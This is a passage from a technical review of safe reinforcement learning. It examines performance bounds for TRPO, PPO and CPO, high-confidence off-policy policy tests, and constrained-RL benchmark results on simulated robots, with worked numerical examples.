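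A change of 0.0025 maximises the guaranteed gain, but larger changes can also have a guarantee. Kakade and Langford's original theorem allows up to 0.0101 when the candidate has the same advantage in every visited state and no larger advantage in any other state. The Gaussian update is only 12 times that limit. But this case is far more favourable than ordinary training, where the average advantage is usually a small fraction of the largest. The measured KL divergence is also an average over states, while the guarantee depends on the maximum. Sandhu and Parr are therefore right that practical updates are far too large for the proof, and a factor of 20 is probably an understatement for realistic advantages.

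### Moving the data instead of shrinking the step

Sandhu and Parr respond to the performance difference lemma in a different way. If the danger is that the new policy visits states missing from the data, the agent can collect data from those states before it commits to the new policy. Their method, SV-PPO, separates two policies:

1. A behavioural policy collects the data and changes in every round through ordinary PPO updates.
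2. A target policy stays fixed while the critic learns its values from these data, with corrections for the difference between the two policies.
3. When the value estimates have stabilised, or after a fixed number of rounds, the current behavioural policy becomes the new target.

The target policy can then change a great deal in one update, even though the last batch of data came from a policy close to the new target.

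Ordinary PPO failed in a small four-room grid world where the true values could be computed. Its critic overestimated the value of rarely visited areas, the policy became worse there, and performance collapsed around round 80. PPO then learned to avoid one of the rooms, so it never collected the data that would have corrected the error. SV-PPO kept its first target policy until round 30, while the behavioural policy explored, and eventually found the optimal route.

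They also compared SV-PPO with PPO on 16 Atari games, with five runs each, and on 12 continuous control tasks from the Brax simulator, with 12 runs each. Scores are percentages of PPO's score, and update sizes are average KL divergences relative to PPO's:

| Version and tasks | Median score | Mean score | Target update | Behavioural update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed interval, Atari | 104.0% | 133.3% | 6.11× | 0.94× |
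| When values stabilise, Atari | 105.0% | 113.2% | 1.96× | 0.70× |
| Fixed interval, Brax | 97.4% | 93.4% | 14.89× | 1.40× |
| When values stabilise, Brax | 100.2% | 103.2% | 1.08× | 1.05× |

The claim that SV-PPO matches or exceeds PPO with substantially larger updates holds for Atari as a whole. The high mean for the fixed interval depends heavily on Asterix, where the score was almost eight times PPO's. Without that game, the mean falls to about 118%. On Brax, the version with much larger updates did slightly worse than PPO overall and reached only 73% of PPO's score on the walking robot. The other version kept up with PPO there, but its updates were hardly larger than PPO's. For small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the distance, so an update with 6.11 times the KL divergence is only about 2.5 times as long.

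SV-PPO has an improvement theorem, but its conditions are as strict as those of the older guarantees. The value error must be small on the training data, and Sandhu and Parr acknowledge that nobody can ensure this in deep reinforcement learning. The behavioural policy must also have almost stopped changing. At γ = 0.99, even with the largest possible advantage, the theorem can guarantee an improvement only if the last behavioural update changed the action probabilities by less than 0.005 in total variation. The behavioural updates in the experiments were about as large as PPO's, so the theorem does not cover those runs.

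### Clipping in language models

Developers also use clipped objectives to train language models, where the same limits on the ratio affect rare and common tokens very differently. For a token with probability 0.001, the incentive to make it more likely ends at 0.0012, while a token with probability 0.9 can rise to 1 without reaching the limit. Clipping therefore restrains the discovery of unusual answers more than the reinforcement of common ones.

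The gap between theory and practice also grows with the length of the answer. An effective horizon of 1,000 tokens corresponds to γ = 0.999, for which the weight in conservative policy iteration is 0.00025 in the most favourable case. Clipping that kept every probability ratio between 0.8 and 1.2 would allow a change 400 times as large.

Clipping also doesn't limit large ratios on tokens in wrong answers. If such a token has a ratio of 1,000, the minimum in PPO's objective selects the unclipped term, and the token gets 1,000 times its normal weight. The resulting gradient pulls the policy back in the right direction, but it is spurious if the ratio comes from a rounding error. Such spurious gradients may help explain the collapsed runs in *How Low Can You Go*.

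### Is the bound loose, or does it miss the point?

The bound may correctly describe why TRPO and PPO work but have constants that are too pessimistic for ordinary tasks. Alternatively, the algorithms may work for reasons the bound does not describe.

There is good evidence that the constants are pessimistic. Like the smoothness constant, the bound allows for effects that never fade, as in the two-room example, but a walking robot that bends its knee slightly too far usually recovers within a few steps. The size of the change in behaviour also seems to matter in practice, even when it is far larger than the proof covers. TRPO's limit helped where a fixed penalty failed, the well-tuned versions of PPO kept the KL divergence small without an explicit limit, and large target updates did harm on several Brax tasks. With enough data, TRPO's surrogate also predicted the true reward fairly well,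 as the theory requires.

PPO is harder to explain this way. *Mirror Learning* (2022) notes that PPO violates the core principles of trust-region learning yet stabilises training on a wide variety of tasks. Ilyas and colleagues found that raising the surrogate can lower the true reward even with plenty of data, a problem that better constants would not fix. If the additions in the code improve rewards more than the choice between TRPO and PPO does, a theory that omits those additions leaves much of the performance unexplained.

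The evidence therefore fits a loose bound better for TRPO than for PPO. The performance difference lemma is an identity, so it holds for both. It can also explain the failure in the four rooms, where the critic is wrong in the states that matter for the next policy. The bound's worst-case estimate of how much a small change in behaviour can reduce performance doesn't carry over to practice, and neither does its assumption that the advantages are exact.

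If the bound is merely loose, a user could measure how quickly the effects of a deviation fade in a particular task and justify longer steps, but if PPO succeeds for other reasons, a small KL divergence is not evidence that an update is safe. The average rewards in these experiments can't show which explanation is right because they don't show how often individual updates lowered J. *Smoothing Policies and Safe Policy Gradients* concludes that TRPO cannot be considered safe and that PPO is even further from its origins in safe learning. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a guide to current practice, still advises users to track the KL divergence during PPO training because destructive policy changes can occur even with clipping.

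## Testing a new policy on old data

No proof covers the policy updates that TRPO and PPO make, but a user can still check the resulting policy before deploying it, using trajectories already recorded under the old controller. The check doesn't depend on how the policy was found, so it needs no smoothness constant or trust region.

### Split, search and test

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, built a complete algorithm around this idea. The user supplies recorded trajectories, a minimum performance J₀ and a failure probability δ. The algorithm has four steps:

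1. Put a fifth of the trajectories into a training set and the rest into a test set.
2. Search for one candidate policy, using only the training set.
3. Compute a lower bound on the candidate's performance from the test set, with confidence 1 − δ.
4. Return the candidate if this bound is at least J₀. Otherwise report that no solution was found.

Splitting the data keeps the search from raising the chance that a bad policy passes the test. If the algorithm tested two bad candidates on the same data and each had a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passed could be as high as 10%. A search through thousands of candidates would probably find one that passes by accident. With separate test data, the search can use any method without weakening the guarantee.

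The search still has to account for the test, because a candidate with a high but very uncertain performance estimate will fail it. Thomas and colleagues use the training set to predict the lower bound that the test will produce. Among the policies they expect to pass, they choose the one with the highest estimated performance. If they expect none to pass, they choose the one with the highest predicted bound.

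With few trajectories, this search overfits, and the candidate scores well on the training set but fails the test. To limit this, the algorithm can mix the candidate with the initial policy and choose the mixing weight by cross-validation. At a weight of 0.5, if the initial policy takes an action with probability 0.4, the mixed policy takes it with a probability between 0.2 and 0.7.

### Importance weights

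The average return of the recorded trajectories measures the old policy π, not the candidate π′. Importance weighting corrects for this by multiplying each trajectory's return by

w = Πₜ π′(aₜ|sₜ)/π(aₜ|sₜ)

Importance sampling weights the return of each recorded trajectory by the trajectory's probability under the candidate policy divided by its probability under the old policy. The environment's transition probabilities are the same under both policies, so they cancel in this ratio and don't need to be known. The average weighted return is an unbiased estimate of the candidate's performance, provided that in each situation the old policy has some chance of taking every action that the candidate might take.

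The ratios multiply, so the weights can grow exponentially with the length of the trajectory. Suppose the old policy chooses between two actions with equal probability at each of 20 steps, and the candidate picks the first with probability 0.75. Each ratio is then 1.5 or 0.5. A trajectory that takes the first action at every step has a weight of about 3,300, but the old policy produces only about one of these in a million. The weights average 1, and a trajectory with ten actions of each kind has a weight of only 0.056. The standard deviation is 9.3 and the skewness is 91. By a common rule of thumb, 10,000 old trajectories are about as informative as 115 from the candidate itself.

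Bounds that depend on the range of the weighted returns must allow for the largest possible weight, even if it never occurs. In one simulated mountain-car task, the largest weighted return in 100,000 trajectories was about 316, although the largest possible value was about 2.5 billion. Thomas (2015), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tried Hoeffding's inequality, the empirical Bernstein inequality and a median-of-means bound on a gridworld. He had rescaled all returns to lie between 0 and 1, so zero was already a known lower bound, and none of the three methods ever gave a higher one.

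### Three ways to compute the bound

The rigorous method of Thomas and colleagues reduces the range of the weighted returns by clipping them, replacing every value above a threshold c with c. The rescaled returns can't be negative, so the long tail is on the upper side, and clipping it can only lower the mean. A valid lower bound on the clipped mean is therefore also a valid lower bound on the true mean. In the rare-disaster example, by contrast, clipping removed bad outcomes and made the policy look better than it was. The empirical Bernstein inequality then gives the lower bound, with c in place of the full range. Lowering c discards more of the mean but shrinks the term that depends on the range. The algorithm picks c using a separate twentieth of the data, because fitting c to the data used for the bound would invalidate the inequality.

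The lower bound from Student's t-test is the average weighted return minus a multiple of the standard error. It assumes that this average is normally distributed, just as SSPG assumes the average gradient is.

The bootstrap instead estimates the distribution of the average from the data. Thomas and colleagues use the bias-corrected and accelerated version, which draws 2,000 samples with replacement from the recorded values, each the same size as the original data, and computes the average of each. A simple bootstrap takes the 5th percentile of these averages as the 95% lower bound. The corrected version shifts the percentile to account for skewness, which it measures by leaving out one value at a time.

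The table compares the methods in the two-action example with 10,000 trajectories and δ = 0.05. Every trajectory has a return of 1, so the correct answer is 1 and all the uncertainty comes from the weights. The calculation assumes that the sample's mean, variance and skewness match the true ones, and ignores the data needed to choose c.

| Method | Lower bound |
|---|---|
| Hoeffding | −39.7 |
| Empirical Bernstein | −2.1 |
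| Empirical Bernstein, clipped at 41 | 0.69 |
| Student's t-test | 0.85 |
| Corrected bootstrap | about 0.90 |

Clipping turns a useless bound into a useful one without making it less rigorous. The t-test and the bootstrap tighten the bound by a further 0.16 to 0.21, but without a proof that it holds. In this example, the bootstrap uses roughly the 14th percentile of the resampled averages instead of the 5th.

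### Which way skewed weights bias the t-test

A long upper tail usually makes the t-test too conservative. Most samples contain too few of the largest weights, so the average, and therefore the lower bound, is too low.

A sample with one enormous weight doesn't cause a false acceptance. Suppose one weighted return equals x and the other n − 1 are practically zero. The average and the standard error are then both x/n. At δ = 0.05, the t-test subtracts at least 1.64 standard errors from the average, so the lower bound is negative however large x is. A high bound requires several large values in the same sample.

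Thomas and colleagues point out that this caution is usual but not guaranteed. It depends on the distribution having its long tail on the upper side. If the candidate differs only slightly from the old policy, all the weights are close to 1, so the shape of the distribution depends on the returns. The t-test is then as unreliable for rare disasters as it was in the earlier example.

The effect also reverses when the user needs an upper bound, for example on the expected cost of accidents. A sample that lacks the largest weights makes the cost look too low, so the upper bound is too low as well. Thomas recommends negating the returns and shifting them to be positive before multiplying by the weights. The long tail then makes the bound too cautious again.

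### The term "semi-safe"

Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm safe if, in every stationary environment and for any setting of its other parameters, the probability that it returns a policy with performance below J₀ is at most δ. An algorithm is semi-safe if it would be safe were a "false but reasonable assumption" true. The t-test assumes that an average of finitely many weighted returns is exactly normal. The bootstrap assumes that the average follows the distribution of the resampled averages. This assumption can be badly wrong when the data lack a rare event, because no resample can contain that event.

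Defenders of semi-safe methods point out that the rigorous method also makes an assumption that is often false, namely that the environment stays the same between data collection and deployment. Advertisers, for example, commonly retrain their systems every day because customers change. With thousands of trajectories, the normal approximation may introduce less error than the assumption of an unchanging environment.

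This is a good argument against using a lot of data for a small gain in statistical rigour when the environment is changing. But the t-test's error still matters, because a semi-safe method is exposed to both that error and the error from the changing environment. The argument is also weaker for a robot in a fixed installation, where the environment may hardly change.

### Measured error rates

Thomas and colleagues compared the three bounds on samples of 20 to 2,000 values from a gamma distribution, which is skewed and has no negative values. They repeated this 100,000 times. A 95% lower bound should exceed the true mean in at most 5% of samples. The rigorous bound never exceeded it. The t-test's error rate started below 5% and approached it as the samples grew. The bootstrap's error rate stayed around 5%, and Thomas found it slightly above 5% in a larger version with a million repetitions.

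Both publications describe this gamma distribution as similar to the distribution of weighted returns, but its skewness is only 1.4. In the two-action example, the average of 10,000 weighted returns is about as skewed as the average of two or three of these gamma values. The test therefore supports the bootstrap only for mildly skewed weights.

Thomas and colleagues ran the complete algorithm repeatedly on a gridworld, the mountain-car task and a digital marketing task, with δ = 0.05 and J₀ set to the initial policy's estimated performance. For all three bounds, they recorded no false acceptances on the gridworld or the marketing task, and a rate below 0.6% on mountain car.

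These rates depend on the search as well as the test. A false acceptance can occur only if the candidate is worse than J₀, and a good search rarely produces one. The same t-test could have a much higher error rate with a search that produced many bad candidates. The marketing results also come from only ten runs.

Thomas tested the bounds more directly by fixing the old and new policies in advance. On a gridworld, the t-test and the bootstrap had error rates of about 5%, sometimes more, while the rigorous bounds had rates close to zero. The highest error rates came from combining the bootstrap with weighted importance sampling, which divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of trajectories. This greatly reduces the variance but introduces bias. With a single trajectory, the weight cancels, leaving an estimate of the old policy's performance. As a result, when the new policy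 was worse and there were few trajectories, the lower bound exceeded the new policy's true performance far more than 5% of the time.

Thomas considers this acceptable when J₀ is the old policy's performance, because the bound rarely exceeded that level. But if the user sets J₀ lower, perhaps to accept a slightly worse but cheaper controller, the bias towards the old policy could get an unacceptable candidate approved.

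### How much data the test needs

On mountain car, the rigorous version found an improvement from a single batch of 900 trajectories, or 400 with cross-validation. With 50 trajectories, the rigorous version never changed the policy, while the bootstrap version could improve it. The t-test version needed less data than the rigorous version but more than the bootstrap version. With 5,000 trajectories, all three found an optimal policy.

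These numbers are small compared with the 52,000 trajectories that SPG needed for one tiny update in the cosine example. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ. SPG also has to guarantee every short step along the way, while a test can approve a large change at once. Thomas and colleagues report that conservative policy iteration would need more trajectories to change the policy once than they used in their entire gridworld experiment.

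The rigorous test can also be practical with realistic amounts of data. In Thomas's marketing task, a policy chooses between two groups of advertisements for up to ten visits by each user. From 100,000 simulated users, the clipped bound gave a new policy a lower limit of 0.447% on its click rate, above the old policy's rate of 0.432%. The new policy's true rate was 0.496%. The simulator was based on the records of a large company whose website had hundreds of thousands of visitors a day. But the weights stay moderate in this task because the trajectories are short and the two policies are similar, so the result doesn't carry over to a robot that makes thousands of decisions per episode.

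For longer tasks, it can help to learn a model of the environment and predict a policy's return by simulation. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) combines such models with the bootstrap and, like the semi-safe tests, gives up strict guarantees to use less data. But a model may be wrong in ways that resampling doesn't reveal. If it cannot represent collisions, every model of the same kind fitted to a resampled data set will miss them too.

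### Testing repeatedly

An agent that keeps learning has to repeat the test. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* includes an incremental version, Daedalus, which collects new trajectories with the best approved policy and then searches for another improvement. The paper originally bounded the probability of at least one false acceptance in k rounds at 2δ, which Thomas (2017) corrected to kδ in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*. At δ = 0.05, the bound for ten rounds is 50% instead of 10%. It reaches 100% at 20 rounds, so from then on there is no guarantee for the run as a whole.

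The version that Thomas and colleagues recommend also reuses its test data. The outcome of one test determines which policy collects the next batch, and that batch influences the next candidate. The old test trajectories therefore affect the choice of the policy they are later used to test. Thomas and colleagues expect this effect to be small compared with how conservative their bound is, and the larger test set is a big advantage. But even with the rigorous inequality, the safety guarantee strictly holds only until the policy first changes.

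### Turning the bound into an objective

*Policy Optimization via Importance Sampling* (Metelli, Papini and colleagues, 2018), or POIS, uses a similar bound to choose the policy instead of to test it. Let D be the average squared weight, which is 1 if the two policies are identical and grows as they diverge. If no return exceeds B in absolute value, the variance of one weighted return is at most B²D. A one-sided version of Chebyshev's inequality then gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

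J(π′) ≥ (average weighted return) − B √( (1 − δ)D/(δN) )

POIS looks for the policy that maximises the right-hand side, estimating D from the data. The penalty discourages policies for which the old trajectories are uninformative, so it works like a trust region that widens as N grows.

The inequality holds for a policy chosen independently of the trajectories used to compute the bound. POIS uses the same trajectories to compute the bound and to pick the policy that maximises it, so it favours policies whose estimated returns are high by chance. Splitting the data prevents this by using one part to choose the policy and the other to compute the bound. Without a split, setting δ = 0.05 doesn't guarantee that the maximised bound holds with 95% probability.

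POIS also tunes δ for performance. The effect of δ is easy to calculate for a Gaussian policy whose mean moves by h standard deviations at every step. Over ten steps, D is exp(10h²). The table gives the h that maximises the objective for each δ, assuming returns between −1 and 1, 100 trajectories, and an estimated return that rises by 0.5 for each standard deviation the mean moves.

| δ | Penalty factor √((1 − δ)/δ) | Best h | Effective number of trajectories |
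|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4.36 | 0.11 | 89 |
| 0.4 | 1.22 | 0.28 | 46 |
| 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.48 | 10 |

Raising δ from 0.05 to 0.9 makes the step more than four times as long, but the estimate is then based on the equivalent of only ten trajectories. At δ = 1 the penalty is zero and nothing limits the search. A tuned δ therefore acts as a trust-region setting and no longer describes how often the policy gets worse. AdaBatch's δ of 0.95 didn't describe this either, but AdaBatch was much safer than its δ implied, whereas POIS may be less safe than its δ implies.

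### Keeping the old policy where data are scarce

A test accepts or rejects a whole policy, even if the data support some of its changes and not others. Safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping, or SPIBB (Laroche, Trichelair and des Combes, 2019), decides separately for each state and action. If a state–action pair occurs fewer than a minimum number of times in the data, the new policy keeps the old policy's probability for that action. The algorithm optimises the remaining probabilities with a model estimated from the data. ("Bootstrapping" here means falling back on the baseline, not resampling.)

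The minimum count needed for a rigorous guarantee is large. By a standard inequality, if the probabilities of S possible next states are estimated from N observations of a state-action pair, the total error exceeds ε with probability at most 2^S · exp(−Nε²/2). For 25 states, four actions, ε = 0.1 and a failure probability of 0.05 across all pairs, N must be about 5,000. If the user sets the minimum count to 20, the inequality only limits the total error to 1.6, and the largest possible error is 2. SPIBB may still work well with a low minimum count, but the proof then offers almost no support for it.

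Much of this requirement comes from the factor 2^S. If every action had at most two possible next states, about 1,800 observations would be enough in the example. *More for Less* (Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues, 2023) tightens the guarantee by transforming the model so that each action has at most two possible next states. Proofs in this area have also needed correction. *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches on Discrete Markov Decision Processes* (Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues, 2022) showed that Soft-SPIBB, a variant that allows small changes even for rare pairs, was not provably safe as claimed, and proposed a corrected version.

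*Policy Learning with Abstention* (Sawarni, Jin and colleagues, 2026) combines this fallback with a final test. It considers problems with one decision per person, such as whether to give a treatment. The algorithm uses the training data to find a set of policies that all seem close to the best. It decides for itself only where the policies it compares agree. Otherwise it abstains, which means it uses the baseline's decision. A bonus for abstaining controls how often it does so. The algorithm tries five values of the bonus, tests each resulting policy on held-out data, and returns the first that passes.

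To account for running five tests, each test uses a failure probability of δ/5. At δ = 0.05, this raises the normal quantile from 1.64 to 2.33, so a bound of the same width needs about twice as much data. The method is semi-safe because the tests use a normal quantile.

Sawarni and colleagues compared their abstaining method on synthetic data with two versions of the 2015 algorithm, one using a finite-sample bound and the other a t-test. They also compared it with a simpler method that tests only the policy with the highest estimated value. Across more than 2,000 repetitions, the abstaining method's false-acceptance rate was at or below 0.05. The simpler method did better with up to 500 people, but with 1,000 or more, the abstaining method found improvements most often and gained the most from them.

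This is encouraging evidence for a normal approximation, but it comes from an easy case. With one decision, a weight can't exceed 1 divided by the smallest probability of either treatment in the data. If that probability is 0.1, the maximum weight is 10, compared with 3,300 in the 20-step example. Each setting also had only 100 repetitions, too few to distinguish a true error rate of 5% from one of 8%.

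When a test rejects every candidate, a better policy may still exist. In *A Hierarchy of Policy Learning Problems*, Bastani, Bastani and Chen (2026) prove that detecting that an improvement exists can take substantially less data than finding one. Their proof assumes normal outcomes with known variances, and the comparison covers only improvement algorithms that satisfy a monotonicity condition. A user could use such a test to decide whether collecting more data is worthwhile.

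### Seldonian algorithms and language models

Thomas later generalised the split-and-test design into Seldonian algorithms, which let the user set several limits on behaviour, each with its own allowed probability of failure. These limits need not involve the reward.

Importance weights are of little use for testing a fine-tuned language model on old answers. If the new model makes each of an answer's 200 tokens 5% more likely, the answer's weight is about 17,000. Developers can avoid the weights by generating fresh answers from the new model and scoring them before any user sees one.

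*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) applies the Seldonian design to language models. It trains one model of human preferences to score helpfulness and another, the cost model, to score harm. Fine-tuning then maximises helpfulness under a pessimistic limit on cost, so that the fine-tuned model is likely to pass a safety test. The test computes an upper confidence bound on the model's expected cost and rejects the model if the bound exceeds the limit. The method produced safe models with high probability in experiments on three language models with up to about three billion parameters. "Safe" here means safe according to the cost model, so the guarantee doesn't cover harmful answers that the cost model misses.

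## Bounds on constraint violation

Constrained reinforcement learning tries to keep the expected cost, which is separate from the reward, within a limit (J_c(π) ≤ d) while the policy is still changing, whereas a safety test checks the limit once, before deployment. *Constrained Policy Optimization* presents CPO, the standard algorithm with a proof, which adds a cost limit to TRPO's trust region.

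### The worst case after one CPO update

CPO can't measure a new policy's cost before running it, so it predicts the cost with a surrogate like TRPO's:

predicted cost = J_c(π) + E[ A_c(s, a) ]/(1 − γ)

The cost advantage A_c(s, a) is the advantage with cost in place of reward, and the average is the same as in TRPO's surrogate. CPO picks the policy with the highest surrogate reward among those with a predicted cost of at most d and an average KL divergence of at most r from the old policy.

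As with TRPO, the prediction can be wrong because the new policy π′ visits different states. The argument that limits the loss in return within a trust region also limits the cost:

J_c(π′) ≤ d + √(2r) · γ · ε_C/(1 − γ)²

where ε_C is the largest expected cost advantage of the new policy in any state, in absolute value.

With r = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε_C = 1, the permitted excess is about 1,400, the same as the permitted loss in return. If the cost per step lies between 0 and 1, no policy can have a discounted cost above 100, so the theorem doesn't rule out even a policy that incurs the maximum cost at every step. Setting ε_C to 1 isn't especially pessimistic, since a mistake that leads to permanent violation can have a cost advantage of almost 100. Limiting the excess to 1 would require a trust region of r ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁹.

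Benchmark limits are far smaller than 1,400, but they usually apply to undiscounted total cost. In Safety Gym, a set of simulated navigation tasks that Ray, Achiam and Amodei released in 2019, the usual limit is 25 per episode of 1,000 steps. If the cost is spread evenly, this is 0.025 per step, or a discounted total of 2.5 at γ = 0.99, so the permitted excess of 1,400 is 560 times the limit.

Discounting can also hide violations. Suppose each fall incurs a cost of 1 and ends the episode, and the discounted limit is 0.05. At γ = 0.99, a robot that falls in every episode after 300 steps satisfies this limit, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is 0.049. A γ closer to 1 reduces the distortion but loosens the bound. At γ = 0.999, the bound permits an excess of about 141,000, while the maximum cost is 1,000. For costs averaged over an endless run without discounting, *ACPO* (2023) notes that the result behind CPO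 becomes trivial and derives a different bound.

### What the implementation approximates

Achiam and colleagues also describe an update that adds the worst-case error to the predicted cost before comparing it with d. If the agent knew all the quantities exactly, the updated policy would never exceed the limit. With γ = 0.99 and ε_C = 1, the worst-case error is about 14,000 times the square root of the KL divergence. If the current policy's cost is 1 below the limit and the surrogate predicts no change, the KL divergence can be at most 5 × 10⁻⁹, which for a Gaussian policy is a shift of the mean by a ten-thousandth of a standard deviation. CPO drops the added error because such steps would be too small in practice, so its theorem only bounds how far the resulting policy can exceed the limit.

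The implementation makes further approximations:

- It replaces the reward and cost surrogates with linear functions of the parameters, and the KL divergence with a quadratic one. For a single cost limit, the resulting problem has an exact solution.
- It estimates the current cost, the advantages and the gradients from sampled trajectories.
- It shortens the proposed step until the sampled surrogate satisfies the limit. This catches errors from the linear approximation but not errors in the surrogate itself.
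- If no step within the trust region satisfies the linearised limit, it takes a recovery step, which ignores the reward and only tries to reduce the cost.

The theorem does not account for sampling error. Suppose the true cost is 26, the limit is 25, and the estimate has a standard error of 2. If the error is normally distributed, the estimate is below the limit 31% of the time, and CPO then treats an unsafe policy as safe. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026), which extends CPO's analysis, also leaves estimation error out of its bounds and keeps the factor 1/(1 − γ)².

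The theorem doesn't cover recovery steps either, because it assumes that the new policy's predicted cost is within the limit. While this holds, the permitted excess is the same at every update and doesn't accumulate, unlike the losses under bounded worsening. But once a policy is far over the limit, a small trust region may contain no policy whose predicted cost is within it, in which case the theorem doesn't apply.

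In most of their experiments, Achiam and colleagues left a margin for approximation errors by adding to the cost the estimated probability of soon entering an unsafe state. This almost completely offset the errors, although CPO nearly satisfied the limits without it.

### Adjusting a penalty during training

Lagrangian methods subtract a weighted cost from the reward and maximise J(π) − λJ_c(π), where the penalty weight λ changes during training:

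λₖ₊₁ = max( 0, λₖ + η(J_c(πₖ) − d) )

The weight λ rises while the cost is above the limit and falls while it is below, at a speed set by the learning rate η. Suppose λ starts at 0, η is 0.01, the limit is 25 and the cost stays at 65. Each update then raises λ by 0.4. If the policy starts to avoid hazards only at λ = 2, it violates the limit for five updates first. Convergence proofs for such methods concern the final policy, so they do not rule out violations during training.

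A fixed penalty avoids this delay but is hard to choose. When Achiam and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot to run in a circle without leaving a safe area, a penalty weight of 1 led to a very high constraint cost, while with a weight of 5 the robot never learned to earn any reward. CPO kept the cost close to the limit. The Lagrangian method usually satisfied the limit by the end but exceeded it during training, for example when the four-legged robot learned to run. Starting with λ = 1,000 prevented violations in the simplest tasks but could substantially reduce the reward.

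### Violations in benchmarks

In the 2019 Safety Gym experiments, Lagrangian versions of PPO and TRPO kept costs near the limit more reliably than CPO did, reversing the earlier ranking. Ray and colleagues attributed CPO's worse result to its approximation errors.

Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026), in *SafeExplorer*, compared CPO and PPO-Lagrangian on three simulated walking robots: HalfCheetah, which moves in a plane, the four-legged Ant, and a model of the commercial Unitree Go1. A fall cost 1 and ended the episode, and the limit was 0.05 per episode, so at most 5% of episodes should have ended in a fall. Their own method, SafeExplorer, has no cost limit but hands control to a separate recovery policy when the robot leaves a safe region. The table gives the average number of falls during training, over ten runs per method:

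| Method | HalfCheetah | Ant | Go1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3,899 | 37,600 | 17,458 |
| CPO | 17 | 838 | 37,364 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 9 | 3,586 | 12,859 |
| SafeExplorer | 15 | 866 | 830 |

Episodes lasted at most 1,000 steps, and training took 8 million steps on HalfCheetah and Ant and 16 million on Go1. Estimated from these numbers, the share of episodes that ended in a fall was about 0.2% or less on HalfCheetah for both constrained methods. On Ant it was about 10% for CPO and at least 31% for PPO-Lagrangian. On Go1 it was at least 70% for CPO and at least 45% for PPO-Lagrangian.

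These shares cover all of training, including the early updates, when violations are hardest to avoid. But on Go1, CPO still exceeded the limit after converging. Its cost was 0.96 per episode, 19 times the limit, so nearly every episode ended in a fall. It also fell more often than PPO, which had no cost limit, and earned about a tenth of PPO's reward.

SafeExplorer had far fewer falls on Go1 and about as many as CPO on Ant, where it earned 2.3 times the reward. However, it started with a trained recovery policy, which the constrained methods lacked, and training that policy also causes falls. Daneshmand and colleagues report 255, 43 and 21 times fewer falls than PPO on the three robots, but these factors drop to 21, 2.0 and 2.8 when they count all the falls from training the recovery policy towards a single run.

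### A loose bound and a broken limit

CPO's result on Go1 doesn't contradict its theorem. Under the theorem, CPO could exceed its cost limit by as much as 1,400, but the cost of an episode could not exceed 1, so no result could have broken the bound. A bound this loose doesn't by itself mean that CPO will exceed its limit. The theorem was just as uninformative on HalfCheetah, where CPO stayed well within its limit.

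The violation on Go1 is a failure of the algorithm. CPO's update rule requires the predicted cost to stay within the limit, and *Constrained Policy Optimization* guarantees near-satisfaction at each iteration. A user who doesn't work out how much excess this guarantee permits would expect the limit to hold approximately. With a cost of 0.96 and a limit of 0.05, a small trust region is unlikely to contain any policy whose predicted cost is within the limit. CPO was therefore probably taking recovery steps by the end, which the theorem doesn't cover, and these steps failed to bring the cost down.

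Proving a tighter bound would not by itself reduce the number of falls, because the algorithm would take the same steps until someone changed it. Users could still treat the bound as a warning or use it to justify a particular trust region. An algorithm could also stay within its limit on Go1 even if its bound were useless.

Daneshmand and colleagues argue that the constrained methods failed because they penalise falls only after they happen. This is plausible for PPO-Lagrangian, but CPO also predicts the constraint cost before each update. Running many extra episodes before and after each update could show why those predictions failed. If they were wrong even with accurate advantages, the cause would be the change in visited states, and if they were wrong only with the usual number of samples, it would be estimation error.

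### Checking SafeExplorer's bound

Because the recovery policy takes over outside the safe region, SafeExplorer's training data come from a mixture of two policies. The method computes the policy gradient only from steps where the learned policy acted, which makes the basic estimator unbiased for the mixture's performance, J_mix. The learned policy's performance on its own, J, may differ. Daneshmand and colleagues prove that

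|J − J_mix| ≤ 2Rp/(1 − γ)²

where R is the maximum reward and p is the discounted share of time that the learned policy would spend outside the safe region if nobody intervened. The proof uses the performance difference lemma. The two policies agree inside the region, so only the time outside it contributes to the difference.

Since J and J_mix cannot differ by more than 2R/(1 − γ), the bound is informative only if p is below 1 − γ, which is 1% at γ = 0.99. Training doesn't reveal p, because the recovery policy intervenes. On Go1, that policy was still in control for about 5% of steps at the end of training. If p were also 5%, the bound would be 1,000R, five times the largest possible gap.

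Daneshmand and colleagues use the bound only to predict that the gap shrinks as the policy learns to stay inside the region. They compared this prediction with measured gaps in ten runs per robot. The gap closed to within the variation between runs on HalfCheetah and Ant, but remained on Go1, where the recovery policy stayed active. The theorem was therefore correct about what drives the gap, although its constant was too large to be useful.

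The theorem concerns reward and does not limit the number of falls. The recovery policy can also fail. In tests that started from states trained policies had reached, it succeeded 97–100% of the time on HalfCheetah and Go1 but only 70–91% on Ant. On a fourth robot, a poor recovery policy led to about three times as many falls as PPO alone.

### Guarantees for a humanoid and a drone

Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies in simulation and then ran them on a Unitree G1 humanoid and a small Crazyflie drone. Their algorithm, RSGF-RL, filters PPO's updates. Let V be the current expected cost minus its limit, and let ξ be the proposed direction of change in the parameters. The filter leaves the PPO update unchanged if

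aV + ξ·∇V + (b/2)‖ξ‖² ≤ 0

where a and b are positive settings. Otherwise it replaces ξ with the closest direction that satisfies the condition. When the cost is exactly at the limit, V is zero, so any update must be expected to reduce the cost. If no direction satisfies the condition, the algorithm follows the estimated cost gradient downhill.

The safety theorem limits the violation throughout training, with high probability, if each update uses enough rollouts. For a policy with n parameters, the number of rollouts must be at least

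2nB² ln(4n/δ)/ε²

where B bounds each component of a single gradient sample, ε is the permitted sampling error, and δ is the failure probability per update. (A second, usually smaller, requirement concerns the estimate of the cost itself.)

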